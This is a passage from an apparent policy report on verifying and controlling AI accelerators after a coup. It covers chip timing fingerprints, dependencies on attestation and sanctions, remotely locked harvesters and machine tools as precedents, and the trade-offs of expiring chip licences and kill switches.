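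Tee and Happel rented 24 H200 accelerators from a cloud marketplace and ran the test ten times on each chip with each of two seeds. This made 480 runs of about 2.9 seconds. For each chip and seed, they used eight runs as the reference and two as the later check, then looked for the closest match among all the references:

| Check | Correct chip identified | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
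| One run | 98.8% | 97.3% to 99.5% |
| Better match of two runs | 100% | 98.5% to 100% |

At an error rate of 1.2 per cent, an inspector who tested 299 genuine accelerators would get three or four false alarms. Two runs per chip might remove them all, but the interval still allows an error rate of 1.5 per cent. A stock of 100,000 chips would also contain many more near matches than a group of 24. But an inspector normally knows which chip should be in the rack, and checking a chip against one stored fingerprint is easier than identifying it from the whole stock.

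Tee and Happel say they still need to establish whether fingerprints stay stable after a chip has lost power, been transported or run at a different temperature. A looted accelerator would probably have been through all three. They also have not ruled out that an adversary could simulate a chip well enough to produce its fingerprint.

The test's running time of 2.9 seconds is long for locating chips, because a variation of 1 per cent is 29 milliseconds, enough for a signal to travel 2,900 kilometres and back. Somebody who could run the test 1 per cent faster could therefore hide a move of that distance.

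Fingerprints may be more useful in on-site inspections after a change of regime than in remote ones, because timing matters much less when inspectors are standing beside the rack. Testing 299 accelerators twice each, one at a time, would take about half an hour of computing. However, somebody has to record the fingerprints beforehand, at the factory or at the baseline inspection, and keep the unused seeds secret. Monthly checks for five years would need 60 seeds, and recording the fingerprints at eight runs per seed would take about 23 minutes per chip.

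### What the checks need after a coup

Neither attestation nor fingerprinting works on a chip that is switched off, in storage or on a truck. Avellar and Grunewald note that, for the same reason, a delay check cannot detect diversion between export and installation. The same limit applies whenever somebody unplugs an installed chip. In either case, remote checks can work only if the new holder connects the chip to a network that the verifier can reach, which a group training a model in secret has no need to do.

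A check also depends on several organisations, and a change of regime affects them differently:

| What the check needs | Who normally supplies it | After a change of regime |
|---|---|---|
| Secret key | Manufacturer, inside the chip | Stays in the chip, whoever holds it |
| List of keys or fingerprints | Manufacturer or verifier | Safe if there is a copy abroad |
| Timing servers | Manufacturer or verifier | Any inside the country may stop or change hands |
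| Monitoring software | Owner of the data centre | A new manager can remove it |
| Electricity and network links | Local companies | May fail within hours of fighting |
| Repairs and updates | Manufacturer | Sanctions may forbid them |

Nvidia runs the servers that confirm its chips' signatures, so an international verifier that relied on those servers would depend on a company under American law. The verifier could reduce that dependence by keeping its own copy of the certificates and running its own servers in several countries.

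Sanctions could stop the checks even if all the equipment still worked. Nvidia might have to close the accounts through which chips in the country report, and it might need a licence to send an update or replace a failed board. The verifier would then lose track of the chips, even though the sanctions were aimed at the people holding them. An agreement on chips could include a standing exemption from sanctions for location checks, security updates to the monitoring software, and the one-for-one exchange of dead boards. Exchanging boards one for one would also help inspectors keep count.

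### When chips stop replying

Suppose that 20,000 accelerators in one data centre stop replying during a coup. From what it knows of the country, the verifier puts the chance of a power or network cut at 60 per cent, of a deliberate refusal at 30 per cent, and of looting at 10 per cent. Each of these would silence all the chips, so the silence is no help in choosing between them:

odds of looting against a power cut = 10/60 × (chance of silence if looted ÷ chance of silence if power fails) = 10/60 × 1

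The verifier needs evidence that is more likely under one explanation than another. Suppose it finds that other devices in the same district are still online. That would be unusual in a power cut but normal in the other two cases:

| Explanation | Chance before | Chance that the district stays online | Chance after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power or network cut | 60% | 5% | 8% |
| Refusal | 30% | 90% | 69% |
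| Looting | 10% | 90% | 23% |

A power cut is now unlikely, but refusal is still three times as likely as looting. The times at which the chips stopped responding might distinguish the two. Disconnecting the building would cut off 20,000 chips at once, whereas looters carrying out servers with the power still on would disconnect them a few at a time. A verifier that polled the chips only once a day would miss this difference.

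A manager might also refuse for innocent reasons, disconnecting a hall to keep hackers out or because he fears that location data would help somebody bomb it. Iran makes the second argument about inspections of its nuclear sites. Even if the chips later reply from their old location, the verifier has lost continuity of knowledge.

### Harvesters taken from Melitopol

In one case, owners tracked and disabled farm machinery after an occupying army had taken it. In May 2022 CNN reported that Russian troops had removed 27 machines, worth nearly $5 million, from a farm equipment dealer in Melitopol, an occupied city in southern Ukraine. Satellite positioning showed the route some of them took to Chechnya, more than 1,100 kilometres away. When the thieves tried to start the combine harvesters, they found that the machines had been locked remotely.

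CNN attributed the account to an unnamed Ukrainian businessman. He also said that the thieves had found consultants who were trying to bypass the locks, and that the thieves could still sell the harvesters for parts. The locks therefore kept the thieves from using the machines, at least at first, but did not bring them back.

The harvesters were easier to track than accelerators would be. Each had its own engine, positioning receiver and radio link, so it could report its location from a field or the back of a truck. An accelerator card has none of these and depends on a server, mains power and an external network. Looters could have replaced the software that reported its location by the time they plugged it in.

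### Machine tools in Russian factories

Some makers of computer-controlled machine tools, including the German-Japanese group DMG Mori, fit them with relocation locks. If a sensor detects that a machine has been moved, the machine will not run until the maker supplies a code. The lock is meant to stop customers from transferring machines that can make weapons parts to buyers who could not get an export licence.

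Western makers largely stopped selling and supporting machine tools in Russia after the 2022 invasion, but Russian arms factories continued to use Western machines, according to Ukrainian and Western investigators. A relocation lock has no effect on a machine that has not been moved. Factories could have local technicians repair the machines and could buy spare parts through third countries.

There seems to be no reliable public count of how many machines the locks have disabled or how many owners have bypassed them. The available evidence probably makes the locks look weaker than they are, because factories may show working machines in promotional videos but are unlikely to show disabled ones.

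A relocation lock on accelerators would have the same limits. It could disable a card that a looter carried away, but not 20,000 cards that a new regime seized along with their building. Withdrawing the maker's support would also take effect slowly. Even if 9 per cent of the chips failed each year, as the interruptions on Meta's cluster might suggest, more than four-fifths would still work after two years.

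### Licences that expire

An expiring licence would also affect chips that stay where they are. O'Gara and colleagues describe a design in which an accelerator works fully only while it holds a licence signed by an authorised issuer. Each licence covers a set amount of work, which could be measured in clock cycles, for example. Once the chip has done that much work, it slows down or stops until the owner obtains another licence. O'Gara and colleagues suggest the method for exports to countries where theft or diversion is a particular risk.

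Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, reviews several variants, which differ mainly in what happens at the end:

| Proposal | What keeps the chip working | What happens without it |
|---|---|---|
| RAND's offline licence | A current licence | Performance falls to 1% |
| Embedded off-switches | Regular authorisation of thousands of small circuits across the chip | The circuits cause faults and the chip stops working |
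| Region lock | Proof of the chip's location | The chip disables some or all of its functions |

Ansari thinks software location checks are feasible in the near term, but that off-switches still need research and development. He cites one estimate that mechanisms built into the chip would take 18 months to four years to develop, and that it would take another four years before enough chips had them. Most accelerators now in use would be near the end of their working lives by then.

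Slowing chips to 1 per cent of their normal speed may not be enough if somebody has seized a very large number of them. At full speed, 2,000 H100s could exceed Scher and colleagues' limit of 10^24 calculations in about six days. At 1 per cent, they would need about 19 months. But 50,000 H100s at 1 per cent have the same computing power as 500 at full speed, and could reach the limit in 23 days.

The length of the licence is harder to choose. Suppose looters seize 2,000 H100s at a random moment and start training at once. They would have the six days they need about four times in five with a 30-day licence, and about one time in six with a seven-day licence. But a seven-day licence would also shut down every honest owner who could not reach the issuer for a week, and a cut cable or a closed bank account could easily cause that during a war.

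The owners who lost service might include hospitals that use AI to read scans, or businesses with no connection to the fighting. The harm would be smaller if a lapsed licence restricted only one of the chip's capabilities, which O'Gara and colleagues note is possible. If it restricted only the fast links between servers, a hospital's software could keep running, but a large training run would become much slower. Ansari reports that developers have already trained models of up to 10 billion parameters over ordinary internet connections, so restricting these links is becoming somewhat less effective.

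Nvidia opposes any remote switch. *Nvidia Opposes Potential Kill Switch Feature in Exported Chips* (Export Compliance Daily, 2025) reports that the company said in August 2025 that kill switches and back doors would give hackers a way into its chips. Its Fleet Intelligence software can't disable a chip, according to Jacobs in *Nvidia's new monitoring software shows where AI GPUs are running worldwide*, and the CAIS Action Fund notes that the Chip Security Act would not require a kill switch. The security objection is especially serious during a coup, when an official who fled with the licence issuer's codes, or a faction that stole them, might be able to shut down a rival's data centres or license their own.

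### Who decides on renewal

A new government would need fresh licences within weeks of taking power, perhaps before other states had decided whether to recognise it. If the US government controlled the issuer, it could switch off the country's accelerators without imposing formal sanctions. Ansari considers this the main objection to remote disabling, and expects many states to reject a system that gives one authority so much leverage.

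China and the United States, for example, would each be unlikely to trust a licence system designed in the other country. Aarne and Petrie (2025) warn in *Part III* of a report on hardware-enabled guarantees that if one bloc built the processor that governs another's chips, it could hide flaws in the licence mechanism and use them to restrict those chips. They suggest that rival blocs design the processor together, or that each supply its own, with the device locking if the two disagree. The second arrangement would add to the cost and still need a secure enclosure that both sides trusted.

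Several governments could share control of the licences, but they would have to decide in advance what happens when they disagree. If the United States and China both had to approve each renewal, either could shut down all the accelerators of a collapsed state, just as either could block an inspection there under Scher and colleagues' draft. If instead both had to approve each refusal, either could keep its preferred faction's accelerators running.

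A narrower rule would avoid some of these disputes. The issuer could automatically renew licences for chips that attestation or a visit confirmed were still at their declared site, with a grace period of a month or two for sites that had lost power or network links. It would refuse licences only for chips that had moved without notice or remained unverified beyond the grace period. Hospitals and a legitimate new government could then keep using the data centres they inherited. But so could a junta that captured a data centre intact, and looters could use a stolen chip until its current licence ran out.
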